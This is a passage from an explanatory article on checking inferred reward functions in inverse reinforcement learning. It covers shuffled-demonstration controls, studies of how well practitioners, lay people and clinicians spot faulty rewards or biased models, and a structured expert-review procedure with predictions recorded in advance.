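For inferred rewards, the most direct control is to refit on shuffled demonstrations. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), which deals with a related problem in control engineering, explains that shuffling single time steps is a mistake because it destroys not only the link under test but also the similarity between neighboring measurements and their drift over time. The paper instead re-pairs whole sequences and keeps the time steps aligned. In a hospital study, this would mean pairing each patient's measurements with another patient's treatments, hour by hour. That would preserve the usual course of treatment while removing its connection to the patient's condition.

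The researchers should still estimate the effects of treatment from the original records, because otherwise the refit will have the wrong physiology as well as the wrong decisions. They should also repeat the shuffle. If the demonstrations had no bearing on the reward, the real fit would beat all 19 shuffled refits on a score chosen beforehand only about 1 time in 20. This figure is approximate because treatments affect later measurements.

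A shuffle must also disrupt information that the algorithm uses. The cost-map method described earlier compares where the driver and the planner went, so shuffling the recorded steering commands would not change its result. Researchers can instead place each driven path on the terrain of a different drive. If the learned map still assigns grass a higher cost than gravel, the drivers' choices did not cause that difference.

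This kind of control might have exposed the fault in the Tokyo diabetes study's formula, because the medium blood-sugar level would probably have ranked highest with shuffled prescriptions too.

Researchers can also refit on unrelated demonstrations, such as decisions about sedation instead of blood pressure. This control is more demanding because the decisions are real and have real patterns, but the goals may overlap. Doctors also watch blood pressure when they sedate a patient, so a penalty on low pressure could be correct in both fits.

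Three other controls keep the real demonstrations and change the assumptions.

The researchers can add noise features that are unrelated to the decisions, such as the same measurement from another patient. If the largest weight on ten noise features is 0.05, a weight of 0.04 on a real feature is not evidence that the feature matters. This comparison requires all the features to be on the same scale.

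Researchers can also remove constraints by letting the signs vary, learning values that were previously fixed, and starting from random weights. If a sign then flips, the constraint was responsible for the original sign. The new sign may still be wrong, because the features may be correlated. The reviewer should see the results with and without the constraints.

Finally, they can swap in features chosen by someone else. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared several feature sets on three simulated tasks, using trained programs as the demonstrators. They picked one set by hand, using their knowledge of the tasks and trial and error. Other sets came from a list of candidates made up of the measurements, their squares and their products. They scored each resulting policy on the task's true reward, where higher is better:

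| Features | Swinging up a pendulum | Balancing a pole on a cart | Raising a two-part arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | −846.87 | 8.41 | −499.83 |
| Picked by hand | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Selected automatically | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

The hand-picked features worked well for the pendulum but did much worse than the automatic selection on the other two tasks, even though the researchers knew the tasks and had tried several times. It is therefore not safe to assume that an expert will choose good features, even in a simple simulation. The result of using all the candidate features on the cart task also shows a limit on adding noise features. Baimukashev and colleagues suspect that noise or chance correlations spoiled that fit.

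In a real study, a second expert who has not seen the results could choose the new features. The two lists of weights would then apply to different features, so the researchers should compare how the two rewards rank the same patients or patches of ground. An algorithm could also choose the features. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) describes one that builds a small set of features from the demonstrators' recorded states alone, although someone still has to decide what to record.

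A control's result depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the random-weight test on specially made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. One method that had failed the test in Adebayo and colleagues' study passed it on these images. A team should therefore run its controls on its own records, with the same features and display as the real reward, rather than rely on a method's success elsewhere.

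The share of shuffled refits that look sensible estimates the 80 or 20 percent in the calculation above. The estimate is rough if there are few refits. If 2 out of 10 look sensible, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 56 percent, and an approval would raise a 50 percent chance to 97 percent at the low end of that range and 63 percent at the high end. The estimate also applies only to rewards that ignore the demonstrations. A reward that reflects but distorts them may look sensible more often. Reviewers should not know which rewards are refits, which is one reason to mix the refits with the real reward as decoys.

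### Permuted scores in a sepsis study

In April 2026, Tan, Chan and colleagues reported a control of this kind on hospital data in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. A language model read the discharge summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays and scored each stay from 1 to 5 for how well it had gone. A neural network then learned the reward from these scores rather than from doctors' decisions, giving higher total rewards to stays with higher scores.

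As a control, they shuffled the scores among the patients and trained the network again. They then measured how strongly each reward's total for a stay was correlated with what happened to the patient. The last column gives the same correlations for a simple hand-written reward based only on survival:

| Outcome | Real scores | Shuffled scores | Survival only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive without organ support | 0.48 | −0.06 | 0.38 |
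| Time to recover from shock | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Death in the hospital | −0.57 | 0.03 | −0.64 |
| Intravenous fluids given | −0.18 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Vasopressors given | −0.30 | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Quality of discharge destination | 0.59 | −0.02 | 0.41 |

Tan and colleagues report that every correlation for the shuffled scores was below 0.12 in size (the 0.12 in the table is presumably rounded). On a second database, from Amsterdam, none exceeded 0.06. The strong link with outcomes therefore depends on the scores, since the network and its 48 patient measurements do not produce it by themselves. The evidence is weakest for recovery from shock, where the real correlation is only about twice the size of the shuffled one. Tan and colleagues report only one shuffled result per outcome, so it is unclear how much the correlations would change with another shuffle.

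The control doesn't show that the scores capture anything subtle about the quality of care. The scores were linked to death by definition, since patients with a score of 1 or 2 had died and those with 3, 4 or 5 had survived. The language model was also told that going home generally reflects a good recovery, which helps to explain the link with discharge destination. Shuffling the scores removes these built-in links along with any real insight. A stricter control would shuffle scores separately among survivors and among patients who died. The survival-only column gives a rough idea of what such a test might find. Survival alone accounts for much, but not all, of the correlation with organ support and discharge.

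The study also leaves open whether the shuffled reward would have looked wrong to a doctor. Three clinicians checked the language model's scores for 150 summaries and agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but Tan and colleagues do not report showing clinicians the real or the shuffled reward. They plotted the real reward at different doses of fluids and vasopressors and called the patterns clinically plausible. Plotting the shuffled reward in the same way would show whether its patterns also look plausible.

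### What the features leave free

Still, researchers have good reason to build expectations into a reward. Clinicians and engineers know a great deal that a limited set of records cannot show, and ignoring that knowledge makes rewards worse. Random features failed on all three of Baimukashev and colleagues' tasks. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes many of the basic methods as highly sensitive to the choice of features. Pretraining on a hand-made map also improved Wulfmeier and colleagues' predictions.

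Well-chosen features are a reason to trust the reward more before the review, but they don't make an approval more informative. Suppose they raise the initial chance that a reward is sound from 50 to 80 percent, while a wrong reward still looks sensible 80 percent of the time. After an approval, the chance is 83 percent, as in the earlier example with looser features, but the review added only 3 points. A team that chooses features with clinicians and then cites clinicians' approval as independent confirmation is counting the same expertise twice.

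Expert approval still tests whatever the researchers left open. Five weights with fixed signs can be ranked by size in 120 ways, so a match with a ranking the reviewer had already stated would rarely happen by chance. Similarly, if a learned cut-off for mean blood pressure could have landed anywhere between 40 and 120, and the reviewer would accept only 60 to 70, a random cut-off would pass 1 time in 8. The test is much weaker if the reviewer would also find a reason to accept a value outside that range, such as 47.

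The intensivist's objection to some of the creatinine values was useful because it concerned something the researchers had not fixed in advance. A team can help its reviewers by marking each displayed item as fixed, constrained or learned, and by asking them to judge only what the algorithm could have gotten wrong.

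## How often reviewers catch real errors

No published study appears to have measured how often experts catch errors in inferred rewards. Measuring this requires rewards with known faults, and none of the reviews described so far used any. The intensivist's objection to the creatinine values was probably right, but nobody knew the true values, so it cannot be counted as a caught error. Research on explaining learned rewards has not provided this measurement either. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* concludes that its explanations are informative but do not lead to a perfect understanding of the reward, and it leaves a user study to future work.

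The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people wrote or read rewards for tasks with a known objective. Other researchers have tested clinicians with faulty models and journal reviewers with altered papers. People missed many errors in these experiments, including some that were easily visible, but none of the results shows how often reviewers catch errors in rewards.

### Practitioners who wrote faulty rewards

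In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, to write a reward function for a simulated task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The agent's goal is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible.

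A reward for this task has four values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A good reward follows from the objective and is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Any of the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97 percent of participants added other values to guide the agent.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward for all 12 placements of the food and water, and compared its results with those of the best policy for the real objective. The rewards of 16 participants (53 percent) failed in at least one placement. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards worked, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners.

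Each faulty reward had passed its writer's inspection. The writers had more information than most reviewers do, because they trained at least three agents during the one-hour session and saw the results. They also knew that the ten best performers would earn a bonus. But 53 percent is not a miss rate, because participants tried about four rewards each and may have caught other faulty ones. They were also trying to build a working agent, whereas a reviewer's only job is to look for faults.

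Participants also dropped good rewards. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy placements. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One replaced a reward that scored about 138,000 over training with one that scored about 1,000 under the same algorithm. Watching an agent learn from a reward could mislead a reviewer on a real project in the same way, because a poor result may come from the algorithm rather than the reward.

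Booth and colleagues could explain many of the faults because the participants thought aloud as they worked. Most participants (83 percent) chose values by ranking the four states from best to worst. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, which means an agent can collect a lot of reward by staying in a mildly good state.

### How a sensible ranking becomes a trap

One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The resulting reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]:

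| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

Booth and colleagues report that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, but a reviewer could easily approve the list of values. The best state has the highest value, the worst has the lowest, and thirst ranks as more urgent than hunger, which makes sense because a thirsty agent cannot eat.

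An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns about 0.3 on every step without going anywhere. To earn 1.0 it has to walk to the food. Once it gets thirsty there it can no longer eat, and it has to walk back both hungry and thirsty, at −1.0 per step. With a 10 percent chance on each step, thirst takes 10 steps to arrive on average. That is enough for a rough calculation of what one round trip earns, at the shortest and longest distances on the smaller of the study's two grids:

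| | Food 3 steps from water | Food 9 steps from water |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 |
| Eat for about 10 steps | 10 × 1.0 = 10 | 10 × 1.0 = 10 |
| Walk back | 3 × −1.0 = −3 | 9 × −1.0 = −9 |
| Total | 7.9 in 16 steps | 3.7 in 28 steps |
| Average per step | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Average per step from drinking forever | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The estimate overstates the value of the longer trip, because the agent would reach the food before getting thirsty only 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹). Even so, drinking forever earns more than twice as much reward. By the same estimate, a three-step trip is worth making, so the same four numbers would produce sensible behavior in one layout and useless behavior in another. A reviewer could not tell from the list alone which to expect.

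Another participant correctly explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water collecting that reward, and that a penalty for being both hungry and thirsty would make this worse. Yet the participant submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Unless the explanation came after the submission, the participant made the error despite knowing about it.

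Clinical rewards and cost maps pose the same difficulty. Both assign a value to each state, but their effect on behavior depends on how long a patient or vehicle stays in each one. A reviewer who checks whether each value is reasonable, one at a time, is doing what most of Booth and colleagues' participants did.

### Choosing the better of two rewards

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* used the same task and came closer to a review. Its 11 participants, all practitioners, compared two finished rewards at a time and chose the one that better matched a ranking of 12 recorded runs. They could watch video clips of the runs. The correct choice was the reward that produced better-performing agents in training. With only the rewards and the ranking to go on, participants chose correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. More than half of them did no better than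 guessing. One wrote that "it is very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

The fault was usually visible in a single number. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse reward gave a positive value for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better reward never did. One pair was identical except for that value:

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry but not thirsty | Thirsty but not hungry | Neither | Average steps without hunger |
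|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | −5.0 | 0 | 3.25 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Worse | −5.0 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 5.0 | 1.2 |

The best possible policy averages about 96 steps. Anyone who knew to look for a reward an agent can collect by standing still would have chosen correctly almost every time. The participants had all done reinforcement learning research, so they had the necessary knowledge, but many evidently did not apply it to the numbers. More time did not solve the problem, because the six participants who spent longest on the unaided choices relative to the aided ones still did worse without help.

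Reviewers usually see one reward at a time, which is harder than comparing two. A standard model from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell signals from noise, gives a rough conversion. It assumes that sound and faulty items each produce an impression of quality that varies randomly around its own average. If the gap between the averages is d standard deviations, the share of correct choices between two items is

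Φ(d ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A share of 65 percent gives a d of about 0.54. Someone with that ability who judges single rewards, and is equally ready to flag and to accept, would flag about 61 percent of faulty rewards and 39 percent of sound ones. If a reward had a 50 percent chance of being sound before the review, that person's approval would raise it to 61 percent. The figure is only as good as the model and the 11 participants, but it gives an idea of how little an unaided approval might be worth.

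### A score based on ranked behavior

The same participants did far better when they also saw a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. They chose correctly 93 percent of the time with the score, and 95 percent with the score and a plot of the two rankings. The score measures how often the reward and the expert agree about which of two runs is better:

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

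P is the number of pairs of runs that the reward and the expert rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* illustrates the score with a driving example. A reward gives a total of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is to drive in a way that ends safely 90 percent of the time and in a crash 10 percent of the time, which is worth

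0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

The reward therefore ranks the options, from best to worst, as safe trip, risky driving, staying parked, crash. Most people would swap the middle two, because they would rather stay parked than take a 10 percent chance of crashing. Five of the six possible pairs agree and one disagrees, with no ties, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. The one disagreement is serious, because the reward ranks a 10 percent chance of crashing above not driving at all. The score counts every disagreement equally, so a reviewer should look at the pairs as well as the score.

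In tasks that never end, rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score, and neither does reward shaping if the runs being compared start from the same situations. A reviewer who compares two lists of weights by eye may mistake such changes for real differences.

The jump from 65 to about 94 percent shows only how much a score based on a perfect ranking could help a reviewer. The ranking came from the task's own performance measure rather than an expert, and the researchers used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so the score summarized the correct answers for participants. A real clinician's ranking of patient histories would contain mistakes, which would make the score less reliable.

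A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), came closer to real conditions. It asked 11 other practitioners to tune eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and chose the better run in each of 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Six participants saw the score and five did not, but everyone could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, so they could all check whether their weights agreed with the expert.

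Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts for the group with the score and 20 percent for the group without it. The 20 percent has a standard error of 20 points. With only five people in the group, this can happen only if one person's reward succeeded nearly every time and the other four almost never did, even though each person had adjusted the weights about 50 times. The comparison between the groups is much less certain than this result, because one or two different participants could have changed it substantially.

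The score also needs enough data. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 runs had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200 runs, and using 25 runs raised this to 0.93. A full ranking of 12 runs gives 66 pairs. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applied the score to a racing game with 400 recorded preferences and found that it predicted which trained agents people would prefer only once the set of preferences was large enough. The project's main experiments collected 10 preferences per round over at most four rounds, so the score probably contributed little to their results.

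### Lay readers who did well

A third experiment seems to contradict the first two, because lay people apparently read rewards better than specialists did. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people, recruited online, a table of rewards for a robot or self-driving car and asked which of three videos matched it. The table might give 50 points for ending the task while the robot is holding a suitcase. Participants picked the right video in 41 of 45 cases (91 percent), compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing.

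Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this. Rani and colleagues used simple tasks with no element of chance, in which the agent could not get stuck in a loop. Each task had six or seven facts to track and an action that ended it, so participants could follow each video and add up the points. The trap in Hungry Thirsty is a loop, and the agent gets thirsty at random. The practitioners in the other studies would have had to work out an average over many possible runs.

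The videos also helped, because participants only had to recognize the right behavior among three candidates. A reviewer with a list of weights has to imagine the behavior they would produce, and may never think of an agent that drinks forever. When Rani and colleagues asked another 15 people to write rewards for behavior shown in a video, 53 percent of the rewards were wrong, even though the tasks were just as simple.

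Every reward in the reading test was correct for its task, so the experiment had no faults to catch. A participant could have done well without reading the table closely by assuming that the robot would do something sensible, an assumption that would be harmful in a review.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, included a goal that breaks this assumption. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards. Three had goals a player might have, such as eating dots or surviving, and the fourth earned more by losing lives quickly. They then showed 100 lay participants explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. A guess would be right 25 percent of the time:

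| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what influenced the next action | 22.5% |

With the highlighted images, participants most often thought that the agent trained to lose lives was trying to eat dots. With the descriptions of the next action, they chose survival 144 times and losing a life 86 times, although each was correct in 100 cases. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to think the agents were playing sensibly. The summary of expected rewards worked much better for the agent that lost lives. About half of the answers were correct, because only that agent's expected rewards were negative, and participants could recognize it by the minus sign.

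Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they relied on the description of the next action, their very confident answers were right 21 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for their unconfident answers. Confident answers tended to be more accurate only when participants used the videos. These were lay people judging a game, and experts may know better when to doubt themselves, but the result is a reason to be cautious about a reviewer's confidence until someone has checked that reviewer against known cases.

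*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that participants judged an agent's priorities better when they saw how much each part of the reward contributed. But on one comparison, which involved points for changing lanes, even the best group was right only 55 percent of the time.

The closest experiment to reading a cost map may be in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) simplified rewards by grouping situations with similar values, then showed people the result. In a grid navigation task, the distortion this introduced was related to how well people understood both the features and the behavior that the reward implied. In a second task, with a more complex, color-based display, distortion was related to how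 well they understood the features but not the behavior. A reviewer might similarly read the colors on a cost map correctly and still misjudge the route. However, the study tested only whether people understood a given reward and did not ask them to find errors in it.

People can also help to repair a reward without having found the fault themselves. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that carries a coffee cup past a laptop. The teacher focuses on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances, so the robot learns to ignore the laptop. A program looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations and shows the teacher which ones are uncertain. Users then gave more informative demonstrations than they did after only watching the robot. This is encouraging for correcting rewards, but the program detected the problem, and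 a reviewer with only a list of weights would have to notice the neglected laptop unprompted.

### Clinicians given faulty explanations

Medical researchers have planted faults in models and tested experts on them. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays and asked how likely it was that the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases included a prediction from one of several AI models, some of them deliberately biased. Some predictions came with an image highlighting the areas the model had relied on.

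The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without help, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Healthcare Dive gives the changes from that baseline:

| Help provided | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.0 |

The 2.3 points that the explanations recovered were not statistically significant. Yet the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the images showed the biased models relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density has little to do with pneumonia, and any of these clinicians would presumably have said so if asked.

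But nobody asked these clinicians to look for faults, which is the main difference from a reward review. Their job was to diagnose the patient, and the explanation was there to help. Two thirds of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A reward reviewer knows the reward might be wrong and has no other task, so reviewers should catch more faults than these clinicians did. In a reward review too, though, showing experts a fault is not enough to make them act on it.

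The explanations in a more recent study look more like a list of reward weights. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses and lists the ten factors that most raised or lowered each dose. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the recommended dose, and then with the list as well. The average gap between their doses and an expert panel's fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then 0.89, and their average confidence rose from 7.2 to 7.8 and then 8.5 out of 10.

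For ten cases, He and colleagues made faulty lists by shuffling the contributions among the factors. Experts checked that none of the shuffled lists was plausible, even for a rare case. The clinicians did not know about the shuffling. These lists helped them less than the real ones, and they sometimes did worse with the faulty lists than without them. Performance suffered most among clinicians with one to three years of experience.

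The study cannot show whether the clinicians noticed the faults, because He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who trusted a faulty list and chose a worse dose would lose points, but so might one who caught the error and became less confident. One extra question, about whether the list looked right, would have separated the two cases and produced a hit rate.

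In another part of the same study, reviewers' verdicts depended heavily on the question. Three endocrinologists judged explanations item by item, without knowing which version of the system had produced each one. For the original version, they agreed in 89.8 percent of items that the factor affects the insulin dose. They accepted both the factor and the direction of its effect in 63.3 percent, and the factor, direction and size in 52.5 percent. A reviewer who only confirms that an inferred reward includes the right features is answering the easiest of these questions, and might reject nearly half of the entries if asked about their signs and sizes.

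### Journal reviewers and planted errors

In one experiment, journal peer reviewers found about 30 percent of the major errors that researchers had inserted into papers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, describes the experiment, which Schroter and colleagues published in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine* in 2008. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into three papers that journals had already accepted, then sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors.

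The papers reported randomized trials, for which medicine has detailed and widely taught standards, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Reviewers also differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. In what appears to be the same experiment, nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one error, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*.

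People who review rewards might do better or worse than journal reviewers. A list of seven weights is much shorter than a paper, so a reviewer is less likely to overlook an entry. But an error in a weight may be harder to recognize, because there is no rule for how large the weight on creatinine should be, as there is for randomizing patients in a trial. Journal reviewers also have less reason to explain away an oddity, because they do not expect a paper to reveal hidden knowledge. Every altered paper contained errors, so the experiment could not show how often the reviewers would have rejected a sound one.

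Evidence on how to help reviewers catch more errors is mixed. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 systematic review of 22 randomized trials, found little evidence that training reviewers or giving them a checklist improves their reports. Two trials tested adding a reviewer with statistical expertise, and both found that the final papers improved, but both trials came from the same journal. The equivalent for an inferred reward would be to pair the clinician or driver with someone who understands how rewards add up over time and would recognize a reward that an agent can collect by standing still.

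A later study, *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, got a better result with a more specific tool. It recruited 119 researchers who had never reviewed a randomized trial, trained them online and had them check nine points that a trial report should get right. They classified an average of 6.39 points correctly, compared with 5.03 for the usual review process, which had more experienced reviewers. Coin flips would average 4.5. The tool asked about each point separately, so beginners could not skip any, while ordinary reviewers chose what to comment on. However, the nine points concerned whether a paper reported something properly, which is easier to put in a checklist than whether a reward weight is right.

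Suppose each faulty reward has one fault, which an expert catches about 30 percent of the time, as the *BMJ* reviewers did with each planted error. Suppose the expert also flags 10 percent of sound rewards. An approval then multiplies the odds that a reward is sound by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, which raises a 50 percent chance to 56 percent. Three independent approvals raise it from 50 percent to 68 percent.

The second figure is probably too high, because reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same errors. In the Hungry Thirsty task, three people who ranked the states from best to worst could all have approved a faulty reward for the same reason, and the second and third approvals would have added almost no evidence that the reward was correct.

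## Running a structured review with predictions made in advance

Few of the reviewers and researchers described so far wrote down what a sensible reward would look like before they saw the fitted one. Without a written expectation, a reviewer can find a reason for almost any number, as the intensivist did for a blood-pressure boundary of 47. A more structured review has six steps:

1. The researchers choose one question for the reviewers to answer: what the demonstrators wanted, what they should want, or whether the reward would produce good behavior. They then stop changing the reward.
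2. They recruit reviewers who did not choose the features or help to fit the reward.
3. Each reviewer lists what should matter, then sees the feature list and records predictions. Someone outside the team stores these with a date.
4. The reviewers see the reward and rate each item alone.
5. They discuss the items they disagree on, then rate those items again, alone.
6. The researchers publish the predictions, both sets of ratings and the comments.

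### Choosing the reviewers

Health economists have a similar problem with models that forecast the costs and benefits of treatments. *Model Transparency and Validation* (2012) is guidance from a joint task force of two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making. It recommends a face-validity check of a model's structure, evidence, problem formulation and results. The judges should know the problem area, be impartial and preferably not know the results. A clinician who chose the features is not impartial, even if they are an expert.

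ISPOR's *Model Validation II Task Force* is updating this guidance, partly because models have become more complex and modelers have started to use AI. The task force also found that national guidelines differ in what validation they require and that experts don't agree on terms for it. A team should therefore describe what its reviewers did instead of just reporting that it "assessed face validity."

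The best reviewer depends on the question. A colleague from the same hospital unit may be the best judge of what the demonstrators wanted, while a famous outsider may be better at judging what they should want. A panel that predicts behavior also needs someone who understands how rewards add up over time.

Researchers should also report each reviewer's training and experience, because "expert" covers a wide range of both. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) used graduate psychology students as its expert validators.

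### What to predict

A hypothetical intensivist reviewing a reward for treating low blood pressure might record these predictions:

| Type | Prediction | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | More urine output is better | A negative weight |
| Rank order | Blood pressure matters more than creatinine, per standard deviation | The reverse order |
| Exchange rate | A 10-millimeter rise in blood pressure is worth 20 to 100 milliliters more urine an hour | A rate outside this range |
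| Threshold | The low range for mean blood pressure ends between 55 and 70 | A boundary of 47 |
| Missing feature | Doctors also respond to the patient's level of consciousness | No such feature on the list |

Reviewers should write down what matters before they see the researchers' features, because an omission is easy to overlook once they have the list in front of them.

For exchange rates and thresholds, a range is more useful than a single best guess because it shows in advance which results the reviewer would reject. If the range is very wide, almost any result will fall within it. Reviewers should also be allowed to record no expectation, since a forced guess adds noise.

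The researchers can compare the predictions before anyone sees the reward. If four reviewers expect a positive weight on a feature and two expect a negative one, either result will match someone's prediction. The weight can still reveal something about the demonstrators, but a match is weak support for the reward. Refits on shuffled demonstrations help show whether the remaining predictions were too easy. If the reward fitted to the original demonstrations matches nine of ten predictions and the shuffled refits match eight on average, the nine matches give the reward little support.

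### How choice modelers test expected signs

Economists and health researchers have long checked whether inferred preferences have the expected signs. A discrete choice model estimates a coefficient for each attribute, such as price or waiting time, from the options people picked. The coefficient plays the same role as a reward weight.

*Mode and Frame Matter* (2019) used a model of this kind to study preferences for medical treatment. The researchers expected people to prefer available parking, shorter waits, better-qualified and friendlier staff, a better understanding of their symptoms, and lower costs. They recorded no expectation about location or being asked questions on symptoms and general health. Across four survey groups, the only result that went against a prediction was for parking in one group, where the coefficients did not steadily rise or fall across the levels. Most of these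 predictions are common sense, so a match mainly rules out gross errors such as a reversed scale.

Even an obvious prediction can fail. In *Eliciting women's preferences for place of child birth at a peri-urban setting*, a study from Nairobi, the simpler of two models had a positive coefficient on cost, as if women preferred to pay more. The coefficient was negative in the more flexible model, which also fitted the choices better. If the researchers had published only the flexible model, readers would not have known that the sign depended on the model.

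In *Household preferences and willingness to pay for health insurance in Kampala City*, the researchers expected a negative coefficient on the premium because people do not want to pay more for the same thing. They also tested prediction by asking every participant in an area one extra question, which they left out of the experimental design, and using the fitted preferences to predict the answers. For an inferred reward, the equivalent is to check both the signs and the action matching on new records.

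A model does not need readable weights for a sign test. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, raised the cost of one travel option by 1 percent of its observed range and checked whether the predicted chance of choosing it fell. They also computed the value of time, which is an exchange rate:

value of time = time coefficient ÷ cost coefficient

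If a minute of travel has a coefficient of −0.03 and a pound has one of −0.1, a minute is worth £0.30 and an hour £18. For models without coefficients, they estimated the rate from small changes in the inputs. On trips in London, they compared a standard choice model with Mitra, a model pretrained on many kinds of tables:

| Test | Standard model | Mitra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69.8% | 74.2% |
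| Trips where a higher cost made the option less likely | 100% | 50.8% |
| Value of an hour, public transport | £1.76 | £7.47 (median) |
| Value of an hour, driving | £18.30 | −£5.70 (median) |

Mitra predicted choices better but failed the cost test on almost half the trips. Wang and colleagues suggest it learned correlations, for example because wealthy travelers both pay more and strongly prefer certain kinds of transport. The standard model's perfect score is less impressive because the researchers had constrained its cost coefficient to be negative.

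The results for public transport show why an acceptable range needs to be binding. Wang and colleagues cite published values of £5 to £20 an hour for London commuters. The standard model's £1.76 is well below that range, but they call it consistent with the literature for short urban trips. Mitra's median of £7.47 is inside the range, although 40 percent of its individual estimates were negative. Short trips may well justify a lower value, but the researchers should have set a separate range for them beforehand.

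Repeated adjustment can also weaken sign tests. In *Can large language models assist choice modelling?*, Sfeir, Nova and colleagues (2025) describe how modelers usually propose a model, fit it, check its fit and plausibility, and revise it. If a team keeps revising until every sign is right, the final model will pass a sign test whether or not it is sound. The team should report how many versions it tried and what was wrong with the ones it rejected.

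### A reference built from a clinician's instructions

A prediction can sometimes cover the whole reward. The clinicians' instructions provided such a prediction in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, the study of patients with spinal cord injuries. Li and Burdick's ideal reward was the cosine of the angle between the patient's movement and the instructed direction, which is 1 when the patient moves as instructed, 0 at a right angle and −1 in the opposite direction.

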